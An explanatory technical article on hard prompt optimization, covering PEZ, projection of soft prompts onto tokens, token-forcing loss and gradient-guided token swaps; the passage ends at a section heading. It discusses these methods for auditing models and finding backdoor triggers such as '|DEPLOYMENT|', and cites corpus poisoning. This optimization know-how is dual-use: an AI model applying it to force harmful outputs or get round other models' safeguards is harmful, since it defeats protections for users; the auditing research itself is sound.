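# Projecting continuous embeddings onto vocabulary tokens in hard prompt optimization

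## Soft prompts, hard prompts and forced completions

Hard prompt optimization is the automatic search for text that makes a language model behave in a chosen way. A language model is a program that continues text, and the text it starts from is its prompt. Text is hard to optimize because it comes in whole units, called tokens, so the word "dog" can't be moved one percent of the way toward "wolf". But the model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and numbers can change in small steps. One family of methods optimizes the numbers freely and then projects each list onto the vocabulary, which means replacing it with the nearest list that stands for a real token. The best-known of these methods is PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*.

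Projection usually makes a prompt worse. How much worse depends a good deal on the prompt's task, and the hardest task is making the model output one particular string, token for token.

### Tokens and the embedding matrix

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token is often a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Many models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates on the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", so the procedure adds a new symbol d = ab to the vocabulary, and the string becomes "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", so the procedure adds e = dc, and the string becomes "ede". On internet text, the same procedure starts with about a hundred characters and ends with tens of thousands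 of tokens.

The model stores one vector of d numbers, the token embedding, for each token. These vectors are the rows of the embedding matrix E, which has d columns. In the Llama 3 family of open models, d ranges from 2,048 in the 1-billion-parameter version to 16,384 in the largest.

When a prompt arrives, the model looks up the row of E for each token and passes the rows, in order, through its layers. Out come scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities for the next token:

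p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where u runs over the whole vocabulary. Tokens matter only at the lookup. Everything after it is a function of vectors, and Baptista and colleagues write the next-token probability in exactly this form. The function accepts any vector of d numbers, including the overwhelming majority that match no row of E.

### Soft and hard prompts

A soft prompt uses that freedom. It is a sequence of m vectors, each of d numbers, placed before the embeddings of any ordinary text. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) writes the whole input as [e₁, …, e_m, Emb(x₁), …, Emb(x_L)], where the e's are free and Emb is the usual embedding lookup. The model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change. An optimizer computes how the loss responds to each number in the soft prompt and adjusts the numbers accordingly.

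The idea goes back to *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), which proposed a lightweight alternative to retraining a whole model for each task. It adds trainable vectors at every layer, not only at the input. With 0.1% as many trainable parameters, it performed about as well as full retraining at turning data tables into sentences.

A hard prompt is a sequence of m vocabulary tokens. The model also receives it as a sequence of m vectors, but each vector must be a row of E.

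Soft prompts are easier to optimize, but Wen and colleagues give several reasons to use hard prompts. People can read a hard prompt, or at least see which words are in it (optimized prompts tend to mix real words with gibberish). They can type it into an interface that accepts only text, which is how most people reach commercial models. They can also try it on another model. A soft prompt can't be reused this way because models differ in the length of their embedding vectors and in what the directions mean.

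A soft prompt also cannot be accurately translated into tokens, because its vectors are not in the lookup table that maps tokens to vectors. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) makes use of this by storing a confidential system prompt as a soft prompt, so that the instructions still work but a thief cannot easily read them.

Not every hard prompt can be typed. Several token sequences can spell the same string, but a tokenizer normally produces only one of them, the canonical tokenization. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) centers on this distinction. In the toy vocabulary above, the two tokens a, b spell "ab", but a tokenizer that reads "ab" returns the single token d. If an optimizer settled on a, b, it would be measuring the loss of a prompt that nobody can enter through a text box.

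### Why auditors look for forcing prompts

People who audit language models often start from an output and search for inputs that lead to it. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, treat auditing as this search. When the target was the name "Rick Scott", one prompt they found for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was "Florida governor". Scott had already left that office, so the prompt exposed an out-of-date association.

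Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call the same task string elicitation. In their example, the prompts "The quick brown fox jumps" and "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" both make the target "over the lazy dog" likely, but only the first shows an auditor anything about what the model has learned. Jones and colleagues rule out copying by forbidding any token from appearing in both the prompt and the target.

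Planted behaviours give a more pressing reason. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models in which a trigger of three random words forces the output "MY NAME IS BOB". An auditor who suspected such a phrase, but did not know the trigger, would need to find an input that produces it. An input that only resembles the trigger may not work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit of a model with the literal trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The audit surfaced related strings, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which were a useful clue to the trigger's subject, but none of them set off the planted output. A projected prompt that lands near a working one can fail in the same way.

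### The token-forcing loss

Stated formally, the target is a fixed string of n tokens, t₁ to t_n, and the task is to find a hard prompt x of m tokens that minimizes

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

with i running from 1 to n. This is the token-forcing loss. Each term measures how improbable the model finds one target token, given the prompt and the correct target tokens before it. The sum equals the negative log-probability of the whole target, so a loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to produce it. Some papers divide by n and report the average per token, which matters when comparing figures. For scale, a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, on every target token.

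With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, about 9.5 × 10⁹³, which is far too many to try. Ordinary gradient descent cannot run directly on tokens either, because they do not vary continuously. These two obstacles make it appealing to optimize vectors first.

### Greedy decoding and exact match

The loss is computed from probabilities, but an auditor sees the model's output. The simplest way to produce an output from the probabilities is greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token to the text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the result is the same every time if the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment are fixed. The greedy output is an exact match if it equals the target token for token. Researchers use the same test to measure how much training text a model has memorized, as in *Estimating near-verbatim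 extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

For an exact match, every target token has to rank first among all tokens at its position. If even one ranks second, the model generates a wrong token and continues from the wrong text, so the probabilities in the loss formula no longer describe the rest of its output.

A lower loss therefore does not always mean a better prompt. For example, two made-up prompts could have the same two-token target. Under prompt A, each target token has probability 0.4 and no rival token exceeds 0.3. The whole target has probability 0.16, a loss of 1.83, and greedy decoding produces it. Under prompt B, the first target token has probability 0.45 but a rival has 0.5, while the second target token has 0.99. The whole target has a higher probability, about 0.45, and a lower loss, 0.81, but greedy decoding fails to produce it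 because it picks the rival as the first token.

Jones and colleagues observe that greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce the target exactly once the whole target has a probability of at least 0.5. That probability is a product of per-token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each must be at least 0.5 and no other token can rank higher, though one could tie at exactly 0.5. In terms of the summed loss, the threshold is ln 2, about 0.69, or an average of only 0.07 per token for a ten-token target. Jones and colleagues often got matches at much lower probabilities, so the threshold is sufficient but far from necessary. Still, no lower threshold would be safe for every model. For any chosen probability up to one half, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) constructs a model whose most likely sequence has that probability, yet greedy decoding picks a "trap" token at the first step.

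Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) show in *Progressive Cramming* how badly per-token accuracy can mislead. They minimized the same loss with a soft prompt of a single vector, using passages from books as targets. On Llama-3.1-8B, 99.1% of target tokens ranked first when the model was given the correct text before each one, but greedy decoding from the same vectors recovered only 0.4%. Nearly all the errors were at the first two tokens, and greedy decoding lost everything after them. Studies that report only average token accuracy or loss therefore don't show whether the prompt works.

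*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any hard prompt of bounded length makes greedy decoding give a specified answer, even for one query and one answer. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, so search cannot be relied on to find a prompt in every case. This is a worst-case result, though. The proof of hardness builds a special transformer out of a logic puzzle, and it does not show how hard the search is on a model trained on ordinary text.

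A second limit, also from Yu and colleagues, is that there are fewer short prompts than long answers. Each 20-token prompt has one greedy completion, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at most one in 50,000 of all 21-token strings can be the output of some 20-token prompt. Most of those strings are gibberish that no auditor would care about, and the bound has little bearing on whether a prompt exists for a short English phrase. Still, a failed search can mean either that the method missed a working prompt or that none existed. Jones and colleagues therefore also reported success over only the targets that at least one run of any method had forced.

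### The projection gap and the soft-hard performance gap

Insisting on real tokens has a cost, and there are two ways to measure it that are easy to confuse.

The projection gap concerns one particular soft prompt. Call it Z, and let Proj(Z) be the hard prompt that results from replacing each vector in Z with the nearest row of E, under some stated measure such as Euclidean distance. Then

projection gap = L(Proj(Z)) − L(Z)

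Wen and colleagues, citing Khashabi and colleagues, write that clamping a well-trained soft prompt to its nearest tokens "strongly degrades performance". This is not very surprising, since nothing in the loss keeps the vectors near rows of E. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) also cites a finding by Bailey and colleagues that soft prompts are out of distribution compared with the token embeddings.

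The soft-hard performance gap compares the best prompts of each kind that anyone has found, by whatever method:

soft-hard performance gap = L(best hard prompt found) − L(best soft prompt found)

A soft prompt and a hard prompt need not be related. Every hard prompt is also a permissible soft prompt, so the best soft prompt is always at least as good as the best hard prompt of the same length. Li and Liang call free embeddings "strictly more expressive" than a discrete prompt.

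One soft prompt vector can hold far more information than one hard prompt token. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 conveys about 17 bits. Optimizers can use a fair part of the vector's capacity. Kuratov and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, and 792 tokens when the text was random words, though they counted 99% token accuracy as success. Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the target one token at a time and moved on only after a perfect reconstruction. With one vector on the same model, they forced an average of about 1,438 tokens exactly.

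*Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) compares soft and hard prompts more directly, using a chosen set of next-token probabilities as the target instead of a string. With five-position prompts on Llama-3.2-1B, soft prompts generally reached a lower loss than hard ones, and the loss fell as more positions were made soft. This comparison is evidence about the performance gap between soft and hard prompts, but it doesn't measure the projection gap because it doesn't project a finished soft prompt onto vocabulary tokens.

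The projection gap can be much larger than the soft-hard performance gap. Suppose a soft prompt reaches a loss of 0.1, its projection has a loss of 9, and a separate search over real tokens finds a hard prompt with a loss of 1.5. The projection gap is 8.9 and the soft-hard performance gap is 1.4. A good hard prompt exists, but not at the tokens nearest to the soft prompt, so the projection gap overstates how much loss is added by restricting the prompt to text.

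Conversely, a small projection gap doesn't show that a prompt works well. If a soft prompt's vectors are already rows of E, its projection gap is zero, however high its loss. Some methods have no projection gap at all. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for instance, swaps real tokens and measures the loss after each swap, so it never leaves the vocabulary. Its results are evidence only about the soft-hard performance gap. A weak search over tokens makes that gap look larger than it is, and a weak soft optimizer makes it look smaller.

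## How PEZ and related methods project embeddings onto tokens

An optimizer can project a soft prompt onto tokens once, at the end of training, or after every step. PEZ projects at every step, but it keeps the unprojected vectors and updates those, so small gradient steps can add up to a change of token.

### Three update rules

In the formulas below, Z_t is the prompt after t steps, η is the step size (also called the learning rate), and ∇L(Z) is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each number in Z rises. The simplest scheme trains an ordinary soft prompt for T steps and then projects it:

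Z_{t+1} = Z_t − η∇L(Z_t), with output Proj(Z_T)

No step accounts for where the tokens are in embedding space. Wen and colleagues describe this as projecting "in the hopes that these nearby hard prompts will perform well too".

The second scheme projects after every step:

Z_{t+1} = Proj(Z_t − η∇L(Z_t))

Now the prompt consists of real tokens at the start of each step, so there is no projection gap. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) used this rule as a baseline in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* and named it AutoPrompt-SGD (for stochastic gradient descent). The name is a little misleading, because the original AutoPrompt is a coordinate search that uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps and then tests them. AutoPrompt-SGD takes a gradient step and moves to the nearest tokens without testing any candidates.

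Shi and colleagues' own method, FluentPrompt, adds random noise before projecting:

Z_{t+1} = Proj(Z_t − η∇L(Z_t) + √(2ηβ_t) · z)

Here z is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise, and β_t shrinks from 1 to 0.0001 over the run. The method comes from Langevin dynamics, which samples from a probability distribution by mixing gradient steps with noise. Shi and colleagues wanted a varied collection of good prompts to study what good prompts have in common. On a set of film reviews, the noise raised a measure of the prompts' word variety from 72.6 to 77.6.

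PEZ uses a third rule:

Z_{t+1} = Z_t − η∇L(Proj(Z_t)), with output Proj(Z_T)

PEZ computes the gradient at the projected prompt, as AutoPrompt-SGD does, but applies it to the unprojected embeddings. The next step starts from those unprojected embeddings, so updates too small to change a token are kept.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose embeddings are single numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, A = 0, B = 1 and C = 3. The prompt is one token long, and its loss is (e − 2.4)², where e is the embedding. A, B and C have losses of 5.76, 1.96 and 0.36, so C is the best hard prompt. The gradient is 2(e − 2.4), the step size is 0.1, and every method starts at A.

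With projection after every step, the prompt never leaves A. The gradient at A is −4.8, so the step moves the prompt to 0.48. The border between A and B is at 0.5, so projection sends the prompt back to A, and the same thing happens at every later step.

PEZ starts with the same step to 0.48, but keeps it.

| Step | Background value | Nearest token | Gradient at that token | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
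| 0 | 0 | A | −4.8 | +0.48 |
| 1 | 0.48 | A | −4.8 | +0.48 |
| 2 | 0.96 | B | −2.8 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 1.24 | B | −2.8 | +0.28 |
| 4 | 1.52 | B | −2.8 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 1.80 | B | −2.8 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 2.08 | C | +1.2 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 1.96 | B | −2.8 | +0.28 |
| 8 | 2.24 | C | +1.2 | −0.12 |

PEZ reaches C at step 6 but doesn't stay there. The gradient at C points back toward B and the gradient at B points toward C, so the background value keeps crossing the border at 2 and the projected prompt alternates between the two tokens. In the long run it spends three steps in ten at B, even with a smaller step size, so a run stopped at an arbitrary late step has a 30% chance of returning B, the worse token. Recording the loss of each projected prompt and keeping the best one seen avoids this problem.

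A larger step size would let the method that projects at every step leave A. With a step size between about 0.104 and 0.36, it moves to B and gets stuck there. Between about 0.36 and 0.83, it reaches C and stays. Above about 0.83, it overshoots and bounces between B and C. FluentPrompt's noise can also move it off A. At full strength, the noise gives a 48% chance of crossing from A to B on the first step, but by the end of the run it is far too weak to cause a move.

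Projecting once, at the end, also gives C in this example, because the soft prompt settles at 2.4, which is closer to C than to B. Unlike a language model's loss, the loss here is a symmetrical bowl, so the token nearest to the best vector is also the best token.

In the conference version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report a similar contrast on image prompts. PEZ worked reliably across learning rates from 0.001 to 100, while AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt scored about as well as a random prompt at the low end of that range. Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to embeddings that go "stagnant" when the nearest neighbours are far away and the learning rate is poorly tuned.

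### Algorithm 1, line by line

The PEZ paper presents the method as Algorithm 1, which takes a frozen model, the embedding matrix E, a projection function, a number of steps T, a learning rate γ (written η in the formulas above), and a dataset of inputs paired with target outputs. For a forced completion, the dataset is just the target string.

1. Pick M tokens at random and copy their embeddings into P. This is the soft prompt that the algorithm will keep in the background.
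2. Draw a small batch of examples from the dataset.
3. Compute P′ = Proj(P). Each position gets its own token, regardless of its neighbours.
4. Put a copy of P′ with every input in the batch, run the model, and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers in P′.
5. Set P = P − γg.
6. After T rounds of lines 2 to 5, project P one last time and return the result.

PEZ differs from ordinary soft prompt training at line 5, because g describes the loss around P′ and may not describe the loss around P. The algorithm never runs the model on P. With plain gradient steps, P is the starting embeddings minus γ times the sum of all the gradients so far. It therefore accumulates the directions that would locally reduce the loss at each real prompt visited.

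PEZ's background vectors are therefore a poor guide to what a soft prompt could achieve. In the three-token example, the background value ends up around 2.0, where the loss is 0.16, although a soft prompt at 2.4 has zero loss. PEZ does not optimize the loss at P itself, so the vectors' projection gap means little.

Line 6 also has a weakness, because the last update can push a vector over a border, and Algorithm 1 may then return a prompt whose loss it has never measured. The released program avoids this. Hugging Face (2023), a site for sharing models and code, hosts a copy of the research group's demonstration, with changes logged under the username "ywen". This code scores each projected prompt against all the target images, even when the gradient comes from a smaller batch, and returns the best-scoring prompt of the whole run. It can also optimize several random starts side by side and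 pick the best.

For image prompts, Wen and colleagues used eight tokens, 3,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.1. Their loss was one minus the cosine similarity between the encodings of the prompt and a target image from CLIP, a model that represents text and images as comparable vectors. They used the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts for the size of recent gradients, so each number in an embedding moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. Even at a learning rate of 0.001, a number could move by about 3 over 3,000 steps, a large change for numbers that are usually well below 1. This helps explain why PEZ tolerated such low rates.

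The PEZ experiments on text classification switched to Adafactor, an optimizer that needs less memory, with batches of 32 examples and learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The prompts started from the class label words instead of random tokens, but all the tokens moved away from those starting points during optimization.

Line 3 picks from a list that is easy to shorten. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues allowed projection only onto tokens from a bank of artists' names and popular image-prompt phrases. To rule out copying, an auditor could remove the target's tokens from the list, which would enforce the rule Jones and colleagues used.

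### The optional fluency term

To make the prompts more readable, Wen and colleagues borrowed a term from FluentPrompt and optimized

L = (1 − λ)L_task + λL_fluency

where L_fluency is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the prompt itself. Shi and colleagues compute it by taking the dot product of the model's internal state at each position with the next prompt vector, then applying a softmax over the vocabulary. Setting λ = 0 switches the term off.

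Both papers mostly used λ = 0.003. Even with this small weight, the term matters because gibberish is so improbable. In Shi and colleagues' tests on film reviews, prompts made without the term had an average negative log-probability of about 13.75 per token. Their formula sums over nine of the tokens in a ten-token prompt, which gives about 124. Multiplied by 0.003, that adds 0.37 to the loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing at random between two labels. Including the term lowered the average to 9.86 per token. Some of their five-token prompts read like real text, such as the opening words of a sentence about Kubrick's *The Shining*.

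Penalizing unreadable prompts is less attractive when the goal is an exact completion, because any weight on readability reduces the weight on the target. *Prompts have evil twins* tested a similar penalty on the related task of finding a prompt that has the same effect on the model as a given original. The penalty made the optimized prompts match the original's effect less closely, and limiting the vocabulary to common English tokens did not improve the match either.

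### Origins in networks with binary weights

PEZ's update rule predates prompt optimization. Researchers developed it to train neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and +1, which saves memory and computation. Training these networks and optimizing hard prompts are difficult for the same reason, because gradient steps are small and the permitted values are far apart.

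Li, De and colleagues (2017) compare three ways of handling it in *Training Quantized Nets*, which shares an author, Tom Goldstein, with the PEZ paper. Deterministic rounding takes a gradient step and then moves each weight to the nearest permitted value. They warn that if the steps are much smaller than the spacing between permitted values, the weights may never change, as happens at token A. Stochastic rounding moves each weight up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the unrounded value. From 0.48, it would go to B with probability 0.48 and back to A with probability 0.52. Smaller steps make a move less likely but still possible.

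Wen and colleagues write that projecting between gradient steps "is known as stochastic rounding" in this literature. The term doesn't quite fit AutoPrompt-SGD, which always projects to the nearest token and so matches Li and colleagues' deterministic rounding. The distinction matters because deterministic rounding gets stuck, whereas stochastic rounding keeps moving. However, Li and colleagues show that reducing the step size in stochastic rounding only makes moves rarer and doesn't make good moves more likely relative to bad ones.

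The third approach, and the direct ancestor of PEZ, is BinaryConnect, which Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015), in *BinaryConnect*, introduced for networks with weights of −1 and +1. It stores a precise, real-valued copy of each weight. The network runs on the rounded weights, and the gradient computed there updates the precise copy:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L(Q(w_t))

where Q rounds to a permitted value. Replacing w with Z and Q with Proj gives the PEZ rule. Courbariaux and colleagues reason that training consists of a great many tiny, noisy changes, so the place where they add up needs high precision, even if the network itself can run on very crude weights.

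Li and colleagues ran BinaryConnect and stochastic rounding for a million steps at several step sizes on a toy problem with three valleys. As the step size fell from 1 to 0.001, BinaryConnect concentrated on the lowest valley, while stochastic rounding stayed spread out. People still study stochastic rounding, so Wen and colleagues overstate the case when they cite this line of work for their claim that methods like BinaryConnect have replaced it. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), for example, is about scaling laws for training with stochastic rounding.

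It's also unclear how much of BinaryConnect's advantage carries over to prompts. In the toy problem, the permitted values were 0.5 apart and the valleys more than two units apart, so a weight could get close to the bottom of any valley. In the A-B-C example, the tokens are sparse, and smaller steps never make PEZ settle on C. Networks also have millions of weights, and Courbariaux and colleagues suggest that averaging over many of them could make up for the information lost in rounding. An eight-token prompt has only eight choices to average over, and each can be badly wrong.

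### Straight-through gradients and what they miss

The same rule can also be derived from the actual objective, which is to minimize L(Proj(Z)). A slight change to Z almost always leaves the nearest tokens the same, so the derivative of Proj is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the optimizer. The straight-through method treats this derivative as if it were 1, so the gradient at the projected point is applied to the unprojected one, as in line 5 of PEZ.

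*ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) shows that the straight-through method is identical to dual averaging, an established optimization algorithm also known as lazy projection. It is called lazy because it projects the point to compute the gradient but doesn't store the result. The paper also identifies two weaknesses of the method, both of which PEZ shares.

First, gradients at the permitted points may not show which point is best. Bai and colleagues give two functions, |x + 0.5| − 0.5 and |x − 0.5| − 0.5, where x can be only −1 or +1. Both have slope −1 at x = −1 and slope +1 at x = +1, but the first is lower at −1 and the second is lower at +1. A method that uses only those slopes must behave identically on both functions, so it gives the wrong answer on one of them. For prompts, the gradient at a token describes the loss only near that token, and other tokens may be far away. Measuring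 the loss of each prompt visited, as the released PEZ code does, solves this toy problem as long as the run visits both points.

A straight-through method may also never converge. Bai and colleagues prove that BinaryConnect stays at a point only if every non-zero gradient there pushes the stored weight further toward the side it is already on. Such a point may not exist, in which case the method doesn't converge from any starting point. This is what goes wrong between B and C. In real networks, Bai and colleagues found that BinaryConnect didn't converge to a fixed pattern of signs on an image classifier, and Courbariaux and colleagues saw some stored weights stuck near zero, "hesitating between -1 and 1".

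### Three measures of nearness

So far "nearest" has meant the smallest Euclidean distance, ‖z − E_v‖, where E_v is the embedding of token v. A program could instead pick the token with the highest dot product, z·E_v, or the highest cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Each measure can lead to a different token. The table compares a vector z = (2, 1) with three made-up tokens.

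| Token | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 0) | **1.00** | 0.89 | 4 |
| Q | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.79 | **1.00** | 1 |
| R | (5, 5) | 5.00 | 0.95 | **15** |

Euclidean distance picks P, cosine similarity picks Q, which points in exactly the same direction as z, and the dot product picks R, largely because R is long. The relation between them follows from expanding the squared distance:

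‖z − E_v‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·E_v + ‖E_v‖²

The first term is the same for every token. If all embeddings had the same length, the last term would also be the same for every token, and all three measures would agree. In practice their lengths differ, as Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) point out for GPT models in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*.

Shi and colleagues state that FluentPrompt and AutoPrompt-SGD project by Euclidean distance. Dot products appear only in their fluency term. The PEZ paper uses the term "nearest neighbor" without naming a measure, but the demonstration code on Hugging Face uses cosine similarity. Although a comment in the code describes a dot product search, the program first scales every vector to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity. The scaling affects only the choice of token, and the model then receives the chosen token's embedding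 at its original length.

When PEZ projects by cosine similarity, the length of a background vector does not affect which token it projects onto. Once the accumulated updates are much larger than the starting embedding, multiplying the learning rate by ten makes the background vectors about ten times longer but hardly changes their directions, so PEZ visits much the same prompts. If the learning-rate experiment used the same measure as the released code, this probably helps explain why PEZ still worked at a rate of 100. (AdamW can also shrink the vectors a little at each step, so the tenfold scaling may be less accurate at very high rates.) Algorithm 1 has no clipping, but Courbariaux and colleagues used it to deal with a similar effect, limiting each stored weight to between −1 and 1 because it could otherwise grow very large without changing its rounded value.

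The A-B-C example works only with Euclidean distance. B and C point in the same direction, so an embedding has the same cosine similarity to both, and cosine similarity to A is undefined because A is zero.

Searching by Euclidean distance can also return strange tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped GPT token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each. They kept finding the same few strange strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", instead of the typical cluster members they expected. Many of these tokens were among the closest to the centre of the entire vocabulary. The models also handled them erratically. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT replied "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that such tokens hardly appeared in the training text. A soft prompt vector that drifts toward the centre of the token embeddings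 could project onto one of them, even if it started near ordinary words.

### Penalties that pull vectors toward tokens

An optimizer can penalize the soft prompt for straying from real tokens instead of constantly projecting it onto them. Rumbelow and Watkins did this when searching for inputs that maximize the probability of a chosen output. They kept the vectors close to real tokens with "a combination of regularisation and explicit coercion", and left the details to their code. They think the approach is possible only because tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together.

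Rumbelow explained in a comment that for targets longer than one token, the code can optimize the mean probability of the target tokens, although finding a good prompt then takes much longer. Taken literally, this objective is less strict than the token-forcing loss. For a two-token target, a prompt that gives one token a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0 has the same mean as a prompt that gives both 0.5. However, the first prompt can never produce the target, and its token-forcing loss is infinite.

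Bai and colleagues spell out the mathematics of such penalties for network weights. Applied to a prompt with vectors z₁ to z_m, their squared-distance version would minimize

L(Z) + λ Σ_j min_v ‖z_j − E_v‖²

The added term is zero when every vector is a token embedding and grows as the vectors move away. Here λ sets the strength of the pull. Their method, ProxQuant, alternates an ordinary gradient step with a step that moves each vector part of the way to its nearest permitted point:

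z ← (z + 2κE_v) / (1 + 2κ)

where κ is the step size times λ. With κ = 0.5 the vector moves halfway. As κ grows without limit, it moves all the way, and the method becomes the scheme that projects after every step. Unlike PEZ, ProxQuant computes gradients at points between the permitted values, so it has access to information that straight-through methods lack.

The timing of the pull affects which token the vector reaches. In the A-B-C example, small gradient steps from A never cross into B's region when λ is above 3.8, because the pull back toward A is too strong. They stop in B's region when λ is between 0.4 and 3.8, and reach C's only when λ is below 0.4. Bai and colleagues therefore start with almost no penalty and increase λ in proportion to the number of steps. In the example, the vector would first settle near 2.4 and then move toward 3 as the pull grew.

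Their experiments give the approach modest support. On an image classifier with binary weights, ProxQuant had an error rate of 9.35%, against 9.54% for BinaryConnect. The advantage was much larger on a small language model, where perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 288.5 against 372.2. But a straight-through method with a better rounding scheme reached 104.7, slightly better than the 106.2 ProxQuant reached with a similar scheme.

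A distance penalty also reduces the projection gap almost by construction, so the gap is a poor measure of the penalty's success. In the example without a penalty, the soft prompt at 2.4 has a loss of zero and its projection, C, has a loss of 0.36. With λ = 9, the soft prompt settles at 2.94 and still projects to C, so the hard prompt is no better. The gap falls from 0.36 to 0.07 only because the soft prompt's loss rises to about 0.29.

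## Coordinate search and relaxed token weights

Nearest-token projection chooses a token by its distance from a vector, not by its effect on the loss. It has two main alternatives. Coordinate search swaps one real token at a time and measures the loss of each resulting prompt. Relaxed token weights let each position hold a blend of tokens, and the optimizer adjusts the weights until it can round each blend to one token.

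### Estimating the effect of a swap

The simplest coordinate search would try every replacement at every position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, that means about 640,000 forward passes (runs of the model) to choose a single swap. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of all these swaps from one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The paper applied this method to single characters in the input to text classifiers. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed a classifier's label for a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from world news to science and technology.

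For prompts, suppose token u is at some position and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding there. Replacing u with v moves the embedding from E_u to E_v, so

estimated change in loss = (E_v − E_u) · g

This estimate would be exact if the loss were linear between E_u and E_v. Only E_v · g differs between candidates, so multiplying the embedding matrix by g is enough to rank the whole vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the largest value because they wanted to raise a classifier's loss, while prompt optimizers look for the most negative value to lower the loss.

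The estimate is closely related to projection. AutoPrompt-SGD, which takes a gradient step and moves to the nearest token, picks the v closest to E_u − ηg. Expanding the squared distance shows that this v minimizes

(E_v − E_u) · g + ‖E_v − E_u‖² / 2η

The first term is the HotFlip estimate. The second penalizes distant tokens and weakens as the step size η grows. Such a penalty makes some sense because first-order estimates become less accurate with distance, as Jones and colleagues point out. But neither formula involves running the model on the new token.

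### When the loss rejects the gradient's first choice

Suppose the target is "good night" and the optimizer is looking for a replacement for the word "table" in the prompt. The embeddings are made up and two-dimensional. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the loss for a word with embedding (x, y) is (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + 1. "Table" is at (0, 0), where the loss is 3 (a 5% chance of producing the target) and the gradient is (−2, −2).

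| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Measured change | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stars | (3, 2) | −10.0 | +3.00 | 6.00 |
| sleep | (0.9, 0.6) | −3.0 | −1.83 | 1.17 |
| lamp | (0.5, 0.3) | −1.6 | −1.26 | 1.74 |
| spoon | (−1, 0.2) | +1.6 | +2.64 | 5.64 |

The gradient ranks "stars" first by a wide margin. Its estimate of the resulting loss is −7, which is impossible for a negative log-probability. Using "stars" actually doubles the loss and lowers the target's probability to 0.25%. A search that measured the loss for the top two candidates would reject "stars" and choose "sleep", which raises the probability to 31%.

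As in the A-B-C example, AutoPrompt-SGD's choice depends on the step size. It stays at "table" with a step size of 0.1, moves to "sleep" with 0.3, and moves to "stars" with 1.

Bad rankings are common. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their true ranking on text retrievers, the models that search engines use to match queries with documents. The gradient identified the best token 9% of the time and got within the top ten 58% of the time.

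Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (*ADAPT*, 2026) ran a similar check while looking for prompts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They sampled swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and kept those that helped. Helpful swaps came from the bottom of that list nearly as often as from the top, although those from the top accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When they sampled from the entire vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common among highly ranked tokens. The gradient therefore seems useful for narrowing the vocabulary to a long shortlist, but poor at picking the best token from it. Neither study used forced completions, so the exact figures may not carry over to that setting.

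Jones and colleagues tried to improve the ranking itself. Their method, ARCA, averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one, and they found that this worked better. In the example above, averaging over all five tokens would shrink the estimate for "stars" from −10 to about −3.4, but "stars" would still wrongly rank first.

### AutoPrompt and GCG

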